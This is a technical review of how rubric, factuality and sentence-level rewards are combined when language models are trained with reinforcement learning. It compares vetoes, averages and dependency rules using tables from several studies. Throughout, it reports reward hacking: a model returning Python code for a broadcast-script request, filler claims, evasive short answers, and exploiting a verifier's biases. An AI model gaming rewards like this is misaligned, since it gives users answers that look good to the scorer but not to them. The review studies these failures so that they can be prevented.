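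Biased judges are another possible cause. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) represents a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. The bias might favor long answers or answers that praise themselves, and reward hacking occurs when training increases it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to monitor the gap between a judge's scores and actual quality. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge from another model family grades the same responses, and the researchers track the share of criteria that the training judge accepts but the stronger judge rejects.

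### Gates and vetoes in other designs

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* applies its gate on essential criteria to tasks that combine images and text. For criteria with an exact answer, a language model copies the relevant value from the response without seeing the correct value, and a program compares the two. For the fever question, the model would extract 75 ml and the program would check it against 7.5 ml. This helps detect a wrong dose, and the gate then stops the response's other merits from making up for it.

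The method makes the gate less strict by first rescaling each criterion's scores within a group of responses. If four responses score between 0.1 and 0.4 on an essential criterion, all below a threshold of 0.5, the paper's formulas raise the best score to 0.5. That counts as partial success, so the response passes if it meets all the other essential criteria. This preserves a training signal but allows the best response in a group to pass even when its original score was below the threshold.

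Models trained with the full method scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on average across 15 benchmarks than models trained only on whether the final answer was right. The method also changed the criteria and how they were checked, so it is unclear how much the gate contributed.

The FACES comparison measures how much a gate can change the rewards themselves. High-risk responses received 103.4% of the mean reward under a linear rule, slightly more than an average response, and 27.6% under a gate.

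Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, tested a veto more directly. At each training step, a judge looks for exploits by comparing the highest-scoring response with a reference answer from GPT-4.1. If the response meets a criterion only superficially, the judge rewrites that criterion or adds a new one that forbids the trick. In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, and the model satisfied the rubric by returning a Python script. The new criterion required a broadcast script.

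The reward is the average of all the verdicts, multiplied by the verdict on each of these new criteria. Each verdict is 0 or 1, so breaking any new criterion reduces the reward to zero. Li and colleagues compared this veto with a weighted average that included the new criteria but gave them no veto. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base and tested it on three instruction-following benchmarks.

| Reward | Arena-Hard | InfoBench | FollowBench |
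|---|---|---|---|
| Original criteria, averaged | 2.0 | 81.2 | 2.65 |
| New criteria included in the average | 3.4 | 80.8 | 2.80 |
| New criteria as vetoes | 5.3 | 82.9 | 2.91 |
| Vetoes, but no reference answers | 4.4 | 77.4 | 2.57 |

The veto did better than the average on all three benchmarks, but the differences were modest. Each training run also generated its own new criteria, so the two versions didn't enforce exactly the same rules. Still, this is the clearest evidence in these experiments that a veto can outperform an average when it targets specific exploits.

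The last row shows the risk of false alarms under a veto. Without reference answers, the judge had to spot exploits from its own knowledge, and the model trained with vetoes did worse on two of the three benchmarks than one trained on the original criteria alone. Human reviewers agreed with 99.1% of the judge's decisions about exploits when it had a reference answer, but with only 67.1% when it didn't.

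Li and colleagues note that similar vetoes worked in earlier rubric research, including *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025). *CARE*'s vetoes target attempts to game a rubric, so its results don't show how well a veto would prevent factual errors or dangerous advice.

### Criteria that depend on one another

A veto removes the whole reward, but some flaws undermine only part of an answer. If the paracetamol dose is wrong, a clear explanation of how often to repeat it has little value, but the advice about fluids is still useful. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose GEAR, a rule that reflects such dependencies.

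Before training, a language model identifies which criteria depend on which others. Suppose criterion i has one prerequisite, j. Its adjusted score is

q_i = p_i × (q_j + (1 − q_j) × λ),

where p_i is the judge's score for criterion i, q_j is the adjusted score of the prerequisite, and λ is the share of the credit that remains if the prerequisite fails completely. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 when criterion i applies only if j holds. With several prerequisites, the formula multiplies their factors together. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores.

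Suppose the judge gives the explanation of timing 0.9 but the dose only 0.1. If the dose is a strong prerequisite, the explanation's score falls to 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25. The advice about fluids keeps its full score. GEAR therefore reduces credit for parts of the answer that depend on the wrong dose, but an answer with enough unrelated strengths can still score well.

The researchers compared GEAR with an ordinary sum and with hard gating, which gives a criterion no credit if its prerequisite fails. The rewards all start from scores for separate criteria, so this tests the formula more cleanly than comparing one verdict per group with one per criterion. They also kept the sum but wrote each prerequisite into the criterion that depends on it. The figures are average scores on medical, writing and legal benchmarks.

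| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gating | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Sum with rewritten criteria | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Hard gating did worse than the sum with both models and on every benchmark, probably because it threw away too much legitimate credit. The medical rubrics had 11.5 criteria and 10.9 dependencies on average, so one wrong verdict could cancel several others. Where people had confirmed that a criterion and its prerequisite both held, hard gating kept 23% of the credit on average, while GEAR kept 65%.

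The choice of dependencies also mattered. On a sample of 500 HealthBench conversations, GEAR scored 62.9 and the ordinary sum scored 56.7, but a version of GEAR with randomly rearranged dependencies scored 55.8. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of responses, human reviewers preferred the GEAR model's response to the sum-trained model's in 72.9% of the pairs that weren't ties.

These results count against gating every dependency, but they don't rule out a veto on one or two critical criteria. Lv and colleagues' benchmarks also mostly measure how well responses satisfy detailed rubrics. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, that kind of score rose while appropriateness fell, so the benchmark scores can't show whether hard gating led to better decisions about urgent care.

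### Limiting the influence of each criterion

*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* also shows when unequal gains cause a sum to misrank responses. Unequal gains give equally weighted criteria unequal influence on the sum. A sum of one judge's scores ranked a pair correctly 99.0% of the time when the response that met more criteria also had the advantage on the criteria with larger gains, but only 86.4% of the time when the other response had that advantage.

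To fix this, the researchers limit how much any one criterion can contribute. For each group of responses, they find a typical low score and a typical high score, and move any score outside that range to the nearer of the two. If the typical scores are −10 and +10, a score of 30 for advice about fluids counts as 10.

Training Mistral-7B on writing tasks with a summed reward that limits extreme scores raised its WritingBench score from 43.3 to 52.2 on average over three runs, on a scale of 10 to 100. With the original scores, it reached 45.8. The two rewards differed only in this limit, so changing how a sum treats extreme scores can matter a lot even without a veto.

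In a mixed response, however, the limit also keeps one serious flaw from dominating the reward, just as it keeps one strength from doing so. If the judge is so sure that a dose is wrong that it scores it −40, that counts as only −10.

The researchers' definition of a correct ranking doesn't account for how serious a flaw is either, because it only counts how many criteria each response meets. Under this definition, an answer about fever that meets nine criteria but gives the wrong dose counts as better than one that meets eight and gives the right dose. Using the importance weights supplied with one dataset lowered ranking accuracy in four of ten settings and left it unchanged in two. This is weak evidence about whether importance should matter, since the correct order doesn't depend on it.

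## All-or-nothing and proportional rewards for factual accuracy

A rubric's author decides what to check before seeing the answer, but rewards for factual accuracy usually check the claims the answer makes. A proportional reward rises with the share of claims that pass, so claims that pass can partly offset those that fail. An all-or-nothing reward is zero if any claim fails. Researchers have trained the same language models with both kinds.

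### From claims to a reward

VeriScore, a 2024 method that several of these experiments use, checks a long answer in three steps. A language model extracts the verifiable claims, such as a paracetamol dose. A search engine retrieves evidence on each claim, and a language model then judges whether the evidence supports it.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, turned these verdicts into a training reward, which they first published in August 2025. They ran many of the steps in parallel, cutting the time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds. If the evidence supports F of an answer's T claims, the reward is

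F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × J.

The first term is roughly the share of supported claims, with 1 added to T to avoid dividing by zero when an answer makes no claims. The logarithm is a bonus for detail. J is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model and 0 otherwise, which is meant to keep answers relevant. λ and μ are the weights on the detail bonus and J. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

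| Answer | Supported claims | F / (T + 1) | With a detail bonus (λ = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, no errors | 8 of 8 | 0.889 | 0.911 |
| Long, one error | 19 of 20 | 0.905 | 0.935 |
| Long, error deleted | 19 of 19 | 0.950 | 0.980 |
| Long, one error, 20 irrelevant true claims added | 39 of 40 | 0.951 | 0.988 |

Even without the detail bonus, the long answer with an error scores higher than the short, flawless one. If the full fever answer makes twenty checkable claims and only the 75 ml dose is false, it earns 0.905, while a short answer with four true claims earns 0.8. The plain share of true claims would favor the short answer by 1 to 0.95, but the reward adds 1 to the denominator, which lowers the scores of short answers more than those of long ones. A flawless answer would need at least ten claims to outscore the long one.

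Lengthening a response also reduces the penalty for an error. Adding twenty true but irrelevant claims raises the reward as much as deleting the false claim. The relevance term can also offset errors. With μ at 0.1, winning the judge's preference adds slightly more to the reward than two false claims out of twenty subtract.

### How a model responds to the share

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several versions of the reward. The results are averages over six benchmarks of long factual answers. The researchers used GPT-4o to judge whether each trained model's answers were better than the original model's, so a win rate of 50% means no change.

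| Reward | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Share only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Share and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Share and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
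| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding only the share of supported claims more than halved the number of unsupported claims, but it made the answers less helpful overall. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes is replied that he is an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then listed correct facts about immigration law. The detail bonus encouraged more statements of this general kind. Adding the relevance term brought the win rate back above 50%, and the researchers' main model uses that term without the detail bonus.

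In the last row, a large detail bonus barely changed the share of supported claims compared with the main model, but it raised the average number of unsupported claims per answer from 10.8 to 17.0. The increase matters to a reader who might act on any one of those claims.

### Paying only for answers without contradictions

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter reward. It is 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between the response and a set of retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise.

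The researchers chose fact-seeking prompts from a collection of real chatbot conversations and saved up to ten web pages for each prompt before training. During training, a keyword search picks out the eight most relevant passages for each response. The language model Qwen3-32B then reads them alongside the whole response, without splitting it into claims. The researchers instruct it not to treat omissions as errors, and a statement also passes if the passages neither confirm nor contradict it, so answering "I don't know" earns the full reward.

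The team trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B with this reward, using GRPO with eight responses per prompt. For comparison, they trained the same models with VeriScore's claim share as the reward, and separately with a judge's 0-to-10 rating of overall quality. The table below shows the results for Qwen3-8B. Lower is better in the first four rows.

| Measure | Original model | Quality rating | Claim share | All-or-nothing |
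|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in biographies | 76.2% | 80.4% | 51.7% | 45.8% |
| False claims on WildHallucination | 47.6% | 50.3% | 29.5% | 29.2% |
| Average of these two | 61.9% | 65.4% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Wrong answers to short questions | 60.6% | 58.4% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 54.7 | 55.0 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Average of ten general benchmarks | 61.6 | 60.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

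*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* gives two starting points for long answers. Its introduction uses the figure for the biographies alone, 76.2%, while its results section uses 61.9%, the average of the biographies and WildHallucination, a test that covers a wider range of subjects. In both tests, a claim counts as false if the evidence doesn't support it. The abstract of the 2026 conference version gives a relative reduction of 39.3% for long answers, which matches the fall in the average from 61.9% to 37.5%.

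In long answers from the 8B model, almost all of the all-or-nothing reward's advantage over the claim-share reward came from the biographies, where it was 5.9 points, compared with 0.3 points on WildHallucination. The advantage was larger for the 4B model, whose average rate of false claims fell from 66.2% to 46.9% with the claim-share reward and to 37.7% with the all-or-nothing reward.

The two rewards differed more in their side effects on general helpfulness, which AlpacaEval measures by having a language model judge answers to general requests. The 8B model's score fell by 1.4% in relative terms with the all-or-nothing reward and by 22.8% with the claim share. The 4B model's score rose from 41.7 to 43.0 with the all-or-nothing reward and fell to 38.4 with the claim share.

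Training on the quality rating made long answers less accurate, as expected under compensatory scoring. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's rating by only 0.1 points. The judge evidently detected the error but gave it very little weight.

### Why the answers stayed informative

Under the all-or-nothing reward, the 8B model shortened its biographies mainly by making fewer false claims, even though such a reward seems to invite short or evasive answers because each extra claim risks the whole reward. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

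The model also became more likely to respond that it didn't know. On PopQA, a set of short questions about people and things of varying fame, it declined to answer 55.2% of the time. The reported figures imply that wrong answers fell by 44 percentage points and correct ones by about 2. When the researchers told the model to guess, it did as well as before (20.6%, compared with 20.2%), so it had not lost the knowledge.

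Chen, Asai and colleagues credit the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point. The conference version adds a proof that the method makes responses with errors less likely while preserving the distribution of error-free ones. The standard formula for the best possible outcome of such training shows why. If β is the strength of the penalty, each response's new probability is proportional to

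original probability × e^(reward / β).

Every error-free response has a reward of 1, so training multiplies the probability of each by the same factor. If the original model was three times as likely to give a detailed error-free answer as a brief one, the trained model will be too.

This doesn't guarantee that answers will remain detailed, because brief answers are more likely to be free of errors. Suppose 90% of the original model's answers are detailed, and only 10% of those are error-free. The other 10% of its answers are brief, and 80% of those are error-free. If training removed every answer with an error and kept the rest in proportion, brief answers would make up 47% of the model's answers instead of 10%.

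Something like this happened when the penalty was weak. With β at 0.001, the model earned the reward by giving brief, uninformative answers, and its AlpacaEval score fell. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. The model was presumably the 4B one, because it used 0.003 in the main experiment, while the 8B model kept its score with β at 0.001. The right penalty strength therefore seems to depend on how often the original model can give a detailed answer without errors.

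The researchers also stopped training if a model's score dropped by more than 10% on any of the general benchmarks. Runs typically lasted 2,000 steps, but the claim-share run ended after 1,000. Since the same benchmarks appear in the results, they aren't an independent test of whether the all-or-nothing model kept its abilities. The comparison may also be unfair to the claim-share model. Its reported AlpacaEval score fell by well over 10%, so an earlier version might have been more helpful, though probably less accurate.

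The final model's biographies still averaged about five false claims, so a strict check would probably have failed most of them. During training, the verifier checked responses against only eight passages and accepted anything they didn't contradict, so a single error lost a response the reward only if those passages exposed it.

### Other differences between the two rewards

The experiment compares two complete systems that differ in more than their aggregation rules.

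| | Claim share | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|
| What the verifier reads | Each extracted claim separately | The whole response at once |
| Evidence | Four 256-token passages per claim | Eight 512-token passages per response |
| What lowers the reward | A claim without support | A contradiction |
| Length of training | 1,000 steps | Typically 2,000 steps |

Both rewards use Qwen3-32B as the verifier, but training is two to four times as fast when the verifier reads the whole response once. Chen, Asai and colleagues describe no relevance term in their claim-share reward either. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, adding such a term with a weight of 0.1 raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4% and lowered the share of supported claims by only 1.6 points. An all-or-nothing reward may therefore be one of several ways to prevent the loss of helpfulness.

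Three further versions of the reward help to narrow down the cause, but none isolates the aggregation rule.

- One pays 1 if VeriScore finds support for at least half of the claims and 0 otherwise. It made answers less helpful, so a reward with only two values isn't enough to prevent the problem. But this version isn't a veto, because it pays in full for an answer with nine supported claims out of twenty replaced by errors.
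- Another pays the share of claims that the evidence doesn't contradict. The model learned to make true statements that were less relevant to the question.
- The third keeps the all-or-nothing reward's verifier and documents but asks for a score from 0 to 10. It also led to less helpful answers, because the model exploited the verifier's preference for certain styles. This is the closest comparison, but the score measures how confident the verifier is that the response contains an error, not how much of it is correct.

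A cleaner test would extract claims, check them for contradictions, and then compare two rewards, one equal to the share of claims that pass and one that is 1 only if every claim passes.

The standard of evidence could matter as much as the aggregation rule. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) had two people check VeriScore's verdicts on 300 claims. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. If an all-or-nothing reward required support for every claim, these wrong rejections would leave many sound answers with no reward. Requiring a clear contradiction before withholding the reward avoids some of these errors but lets unsupported claims through.

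Claim extraction is noisy as well. When Amatya and colleagues ran it twice on the same responses, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. GRPO may magnify this noise because it divides by the spread of rewards within a group. If eight equally good answers receive proportional rewards between 0.90 and 0.92, their advantages are as large as if the rewards ranged from 0.5 to 0.7. With an all-or-nothing reward, the eight answers would more often tie and leave the model unchanged. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* avoids the problem by using a variant of GRPO that omits the division.

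### A second comparison with almost no difference

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, trained four models with both rewards as baselines for their own method. Their score combines the share of claims that are supported with the number of supported claims relative to the number expected for the subject. The figures are averages over five benchmarks.

| Model | Original | Claim share | All-or-nothing |
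|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

Scores under the two rewards never differ by more than 0.7 points. The evaluation somewhat favors the claim-share reward, since VeriScore supplied both. But this bias can't explain why the all-or-nothing reward had so little effect on Qwen3-8B. If it had removed most of the false claims from biographies and kept the correct ones, as in the earlier experiment, the biography score should have risen clearly, but it only went from 39.9 to 40.1. This unexplained difference between the two studies makes the all-or-nothing reward's advantage look less dependable.

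How researchers measure accuracy can also change whether a reward appears to improve it. In *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model only for the correctness of its sentences and tested it on 100 questions. The number of completely correct answers, an all-or-nothing measure, rose from 66 to 84, but the average share of correct sentences, a proportional measure, fell from 90.8% to 89.5%. The average fell because flawed answers, though fewer, became much less accurate. The figures imply that about 73% of their sentences were correct before training and only 34% afterward. Adding a reward for usefulness improved both measures, to 86 completely correct answers and an average of 94.9% correct sentences.

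### True claims that don't answer the question

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five published methods for making language models more factual, including the claim-share reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, but could not fully reproduce any of the published results. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method and compared the results on the same tests. No method substantially improved on the original model.

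This result is weak evidence that the claim-share reward fails. The researchers trained for 400 steps, about 11% of the original amount, and updated only a small set of added weights. They describe the result as a limit on what a tenth of the training can achieve, not as a judgment of the method.

They call statements "filler claims" if they are true but don't address the prompt. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a model trained without the relevance term said it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named several famous ones. The answer scored 0.93 for factual accuracy. Another answer, to a request about a humorist called Shaolin, gave facts about the Shaolin Temple and scored 0.84. The relevance term would hardly have changed these scores, because it adds at most 0.1 and subtracts nothing.

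The average reward rose with the number of filler claims in the biographies, but this doesn't show that training caused the filler. Filler appeared in 36% of the biographies from the model trained with the claim-share reward, the lowest figure among the models that wrote long answers. Excluding irrelevant claims lowered the share of supported claims in its biographies by 4 percentage points, compared with 7 for the original model. On more varied requests, the drop was 15 points for the trained model and 13 for the original. These drops are upper limits, because human reviewers agreed with only 55% of the automatic decisions to mark a claim as irrelevant.

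The five methods' rewards also differed in which answers they scored highest. When the researchers scored every model's answers with every reward, only two rewards gave the highest scores to the model trained with them. One was the claim-share reward, and it did so only because the other models' answers failed its format check. Another method's reward scored the original model's answers above those of the model trained to maximize it.

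Whether a claim counts as supported depends on the source used to check it. Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web lowered the share of supported claims by about 20 percentage points for models that wrote long answers, and changed their ranking. A true claim that Wikipedia doesn't mention counts against the answer just as a false one does.

The reproduction study didn't cover the all-or-nothing reward. Under it, adding filler to an answer with a detected error earns nothing, and adding filler to an error-free answer only creates a risk of new errors. But a response that replaces the answer with filler can still earn the full reward. The reply about garden designers would earn 1 if the documents contradicted none of it, the same as an accurate biography of Suarez.

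## Rewards for sentences and marked spans

A single reward for the full fever answer makes the 75 ml dose and the sound advice around it either both more likely or both less likely. With a separate reward for each sentence or marked span, the advice could get a positive reward and the dose a negative one, so the language model would learn which part was wrong.

### Three reward models for one answer

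In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Wu, Hu and colleagues built an early system of this kind, called Fine-Grained RLHF. A small language model answered factual questions using supplied passages, and annotators marked the errors in about 2,800 of its answers. The researchers trained three reward models on these marks.

| Reward model | Text it scores | Reward | Weight |
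|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance, including repetition and incoherence | Part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | +1 or −1 | 0.3 |
| Factual accuracy, judged against the passages | Sentence | +1 or −1 | 0.5 |
| Completeness | Whole answer | Score learned from comparisons | 0.3 |

Annotators rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended. They agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a factual error or a clause contained irrelevant material, so the researchers scored whole sentences and clauses instead of exact spans.

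Each reward arrives at the last token of the text it concerns. The total reward at token t is

w1·R1 + w2·R2 + w3·R3 − β × log(p_new / p_old),

where Rk is the score from reward model k if one of its units ends at t, and 0 otherwise. The last term is the KL penalty, with p_new and p_old as the token's probabilities under the model in training and the starting model.

The researchers trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method that, unlike GRPO, uses a second network to predict the remaining reward. A token's advantage depends on how far later rewards exceed that prediction, and prediction errors further ahead count for less. A penalty at the end of the sentence with the wrong dose therefore falls mainly on that sentence and the text just before it, and doesn't affect the sentences after it.

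The rewards still add up, so good parts can offset a bad one even within a sentence. Suppose the fever answer says "Give 75 ml, up to four times a day." Both halves are relevant and earn 0.3 each, while the false dose subtracts 0.5, so the sentence earns 0.1. Correcting the dose would raise that to 1.1, so training strongly favors the right number. But keeping the dangerous sentence still earns slightly more than leaving it out.

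For comparison, the same annotators chose between pairs of whole answers, and the researchers trained an ordinary reward model on their choices.

| Training | Clauses without relevance errors | Sentences without factual errors | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers only | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.05 |
| Whole-response rewards added | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.10 |
| Fine-grained rewards added | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 |

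The reward models that produced these figures also supplied the fine-grained rewards, which favors the last row. But human reviewers also found fewer factual errors with fine-grained rewards. In 200 comparisons with whole-response training, they judged the fine-grained answer more complete 19.5% of the time and less complete 9.5% of the time. Their overall preferences were closer. They preferred the fine-grained answer 61 times and the other answer 49 times, with the rest tied, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

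This experiment changed both the labels and the placement of the rewards, but a second one, on toxic language, changed only the placement. The whole-response reward was 1 minus the toxicity score of the finished text. The reward for a sentence was the text's toxicity score before the sentence was added minus its score afterward. These differences add up to the first score minus the last, so for any prompt the two rewards rank finished texts identically. The toxicity score of the most toxic of four samples per prompt, averaged across prompts, fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the whole-response reward and to 0.081 with the sentence rewards. Placing the penalty at the offending sentence evidently helped, although these texts had at most 48 tokens and the detector that gave the rewards also measured the result.

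### Sentence scores without sentence labels

Two 2025 papers present methods that learn scores for parts of a response from ordinary comparisons between whole responses. They build on *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). In that paper, a reward model scores each token, a chosen rule combines the token scores into one score for the response, and training adjusts the token scores until the combined scores match the known ranking.

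Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, score sentences. Their reward model gives the text a running score, and each sentence's reward is the change it causes:

reward of sentence i = score of sentences 1 to i − score of sentences 1 to i − 1.

The response's score is a weighted sum of these rewards, with learned weights that add up to 1. The researchers fit the whole model with the usual Bradley–Terry formula. On RewardBench, this model was 2.7 points more accurate on average than one that scored whole responses.

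Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, score segments of a few words. They start a new segment wherever the next token is hard for a language model to predict, on the theory that words within a phrase are easier to predict than the first word of the next phrase. To train the reward model, they take a plain average of the segment scores. During reinforcement learning, they subtract from each segment's reward the typical reward for its position in the response, then add up the results.

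Both teams also tested combinations of the two kinds of reward model and the two ways of delivering rewards. The figures are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval, and they are comparable only within a column because the two studies used different opponents.

| Reward model | Where the reward arrives | Qiu and colleagues, 8B model | Yin and colleagues, 3.8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-response | End of response | 59.7% | 27.1% |
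| Whole-response | Each sentence or segment | 65.0% | 14.4% |
| Sentence or segment | End of response | 63.4% | 27.2% |
| Sentence or segment | Each sentence or segment | 71.5% | 31.1% |

Yin and colleagues' segment model did no better than a whole-response model when it gave a single reward at the end, so its advantage came from giving rewards throughout the response. In the other study, both changes helped the 8B model, but with a 3B model the last two rows tied at 60.3%.

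The studies disagree about the best unit of text to reward. When Yin and colleagues rewarded sentences, which they also split at commas and colons, the adjusted win rate was 25.6%, lower than with whole-response rewards. Responses also grew from about 2,200 to 2,600 characters. In Qiu and colleagues' tests, rewarding single tokens made a 3B model's answers more than four times as long as rewarding whole responses did.

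The sentence scores can also penalize the wrong sentence, because comparisons don't record why a response lost. If people reject the full fever answer because of its dose, a low score for the sentence about fluids and a low score for the dose fit their choice equally well.

Even when every sentence reward is correct, a bad sentence also lowers the advantages of the sentences before it. In Qiu and colleagues' formula, each token's advantage includes the rewards of its own sentence and all later ones. Suppose five sentences earn 0.2, 0.2, −1, 0.2 and 0.2 after weighting. Before the KL penalty, their advantages are −0.2, −0.4, −0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The first two sentences get negative advantages even though they are sound, and only other samples in which the same opening leads to a correct dose can offset this.

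### Averages and vetoes again

To train or select whole responses, a developer has to combine the sentence scores into one number, and so must again choose between averaging and a veto. In the earlier example, each sound sentence scores +1 and a dangerous one scores −5. The full answer has nineteen sound sentences and one that gives the wrong dose. The thin answer has three plain sentences that score 0.5 each.

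| Rule | Full answer, 75 ml | Thin answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 14 | 1.5 | Full |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.5 | Full |
| Learned weights, with half the weight on the dose | −2.0 | 0.5 | Thin |
| Soft minimum (β = 1) | −5.0 | −0.6 | Thin |

The soft minimum is one of the alternatives to a sum that Yang and colleagues describe. Apart from a constant factor, it is

−β × log(e^(−r1/β) + … + e^(−rn/β)),

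which stays close to the lowest of the scores r1 to rn when β is small. They also describe a soft maximum, for tasks in which one excellent part matters more than several mediocre ones. It would be a poor choice for medical advice, because the best sentence would hide the worst.

Qiu and colleagues' learned weights could act as a veto, because the reward model sets them after processing the whole response. In this example, the full answer scores below the thin one once the dose sentence gets more than a twelfth of the weight. But the researchers designed the weights to favor sentences where the text so far is close in meaning to the complete response, and nothing in that design singles out a dangerous sentence.

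A plain average of sentence rewards did worst in their tests. This is weak evidence about averaging in general, because each of their sentence rewards is the change in a running score. These changes add up to the overall change, so averaging them gives a whole-response score divided by the number of sentences. A good answer therefore scores lower just for being longer.

Yin and colleagues found that a penalty's strength also depends on how training spreads it over the tokens of a segment. Overlong responses tended to contain a few segments with very negative rewards. When they gave a segment's reward to one token and zero to the others, these penalties became too weak, and the trained model's responses averaged 2,666 characters. Repeating the full reward on every token made the penalties too strong, and responses averaged 1,795 characters. When they divided the reward evenly among the tokens,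 responses averaged 2,257 characters and had the highest win rate after adjusting for length.

*S2T-RLHF* (2026) shares a fixed reward budget among sentences and aims for balance between them, which is nearly the opposite of a veto. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026), which trains models to call software tools in several languages, rewards a call's arguments only if the call passes three structural checks. A call that fails one gets −1, −0.5 or 0.5, depending on the check. A call that passes all three gets the average of its argument scores, which range from 1 to 2.5, so good arguments cannot compensate for a structural error.

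A reward model can also use span labels without recombining span scores. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) trains a reward model for grammar correction partly by having it predict whether a correction fixes each marked error. The researchers then remove the markers and the part of the model that made these predictions, and the finished reward model returns a single score. How much one remaining error lowers that score again depends on what the model learned.

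In *Adaptive Segment-level Reward*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2024) train only on the segments whose reward has the same sign as the overall verdict. If the full fever answer wins a comparison despite its wrong dose, training reinforces the sound sentences and neither reinforces nor penalizes the dose. The model therefore learns to avoid the dose only from answers that lose.

### Human marks on text spans

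*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, December 2025) describes a way to train a model using human-marked spans without assigning rewards to them. Annotators highlighted what they liked and disliked in 277 long responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and explained each mark. The same model then rewrote the 1,303 disliked spans one at a time, from left to right. The researchers paired the text before and after each rewrite and trained the model to prefer the later version.

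These pairs resemble the flawed and corrected copies in an insertion test. They show the model which passage was wrong, and nobody has to decide whether a flawed but thorough answer is better than a thin one. Because nobody makes that comparison, the pairs contain no information about how much a flaw should count against an answer's other merits.

Marking spans took little extra time. Annotators spent an average of 455 seconds on a pair of responses when they marked spans and chose a favorite, and 419 seconds when they only chose. In an earlier study by Wu and colleagues, each kind of feedback took about six minutes per question. Reading long answers closely seems to take most of the time. But annotators in both studies had documents to check the answers against. Without such documents, checking a dose would take longer or require a clinician.

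Four people compared the trained models' responses to 40 new prompts.

| Training pairs | Elo from human judges |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1383 |
| Two sampled responses, ranked by an annotator | 1465 |
| Original and first edit | 1525 |
| Original and fully rewritten response | 1612 |
| Each edit and the version before it, reduced to 277 pairs | 1620 |
| Each edit and the version before it, all 1,303 pairs | 1634 |

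The 169-point lead over ordinary comparisons implies a win rate of about 73%, but the lead's 95% interval is wide, from 4 to 247 points. The small advantage over full rewrites was not statistically significant, so most of the benefit may come from having a clearly better version of the same response, regardless of how many edits separate the two. In both cases, the model still used annotators' marks to decide what to rewrite.

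All these tests used one model with 8 billion parameters, and the researchers don't know whether the method would improve frontier models. It also needed a suitable training algorithm, because direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular way to train on pairs without a separate reward model, could fail completely on pairs that differed by one edit. An intermediate version may also be no better than the one before it, because a half-edited response can be inconsistent in style or purpose.

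When all the annotators marked the same 100 items, they agreed moderately on which response was better, but hardly at all on exact spans and reasons. CH-Wang and colleagues treat this variation as information about the range of human preferences rather than as active disagreement. They reason that the annotators didn't have to mark every strength and flaw, and might well have endorsed one another's marks if asked.

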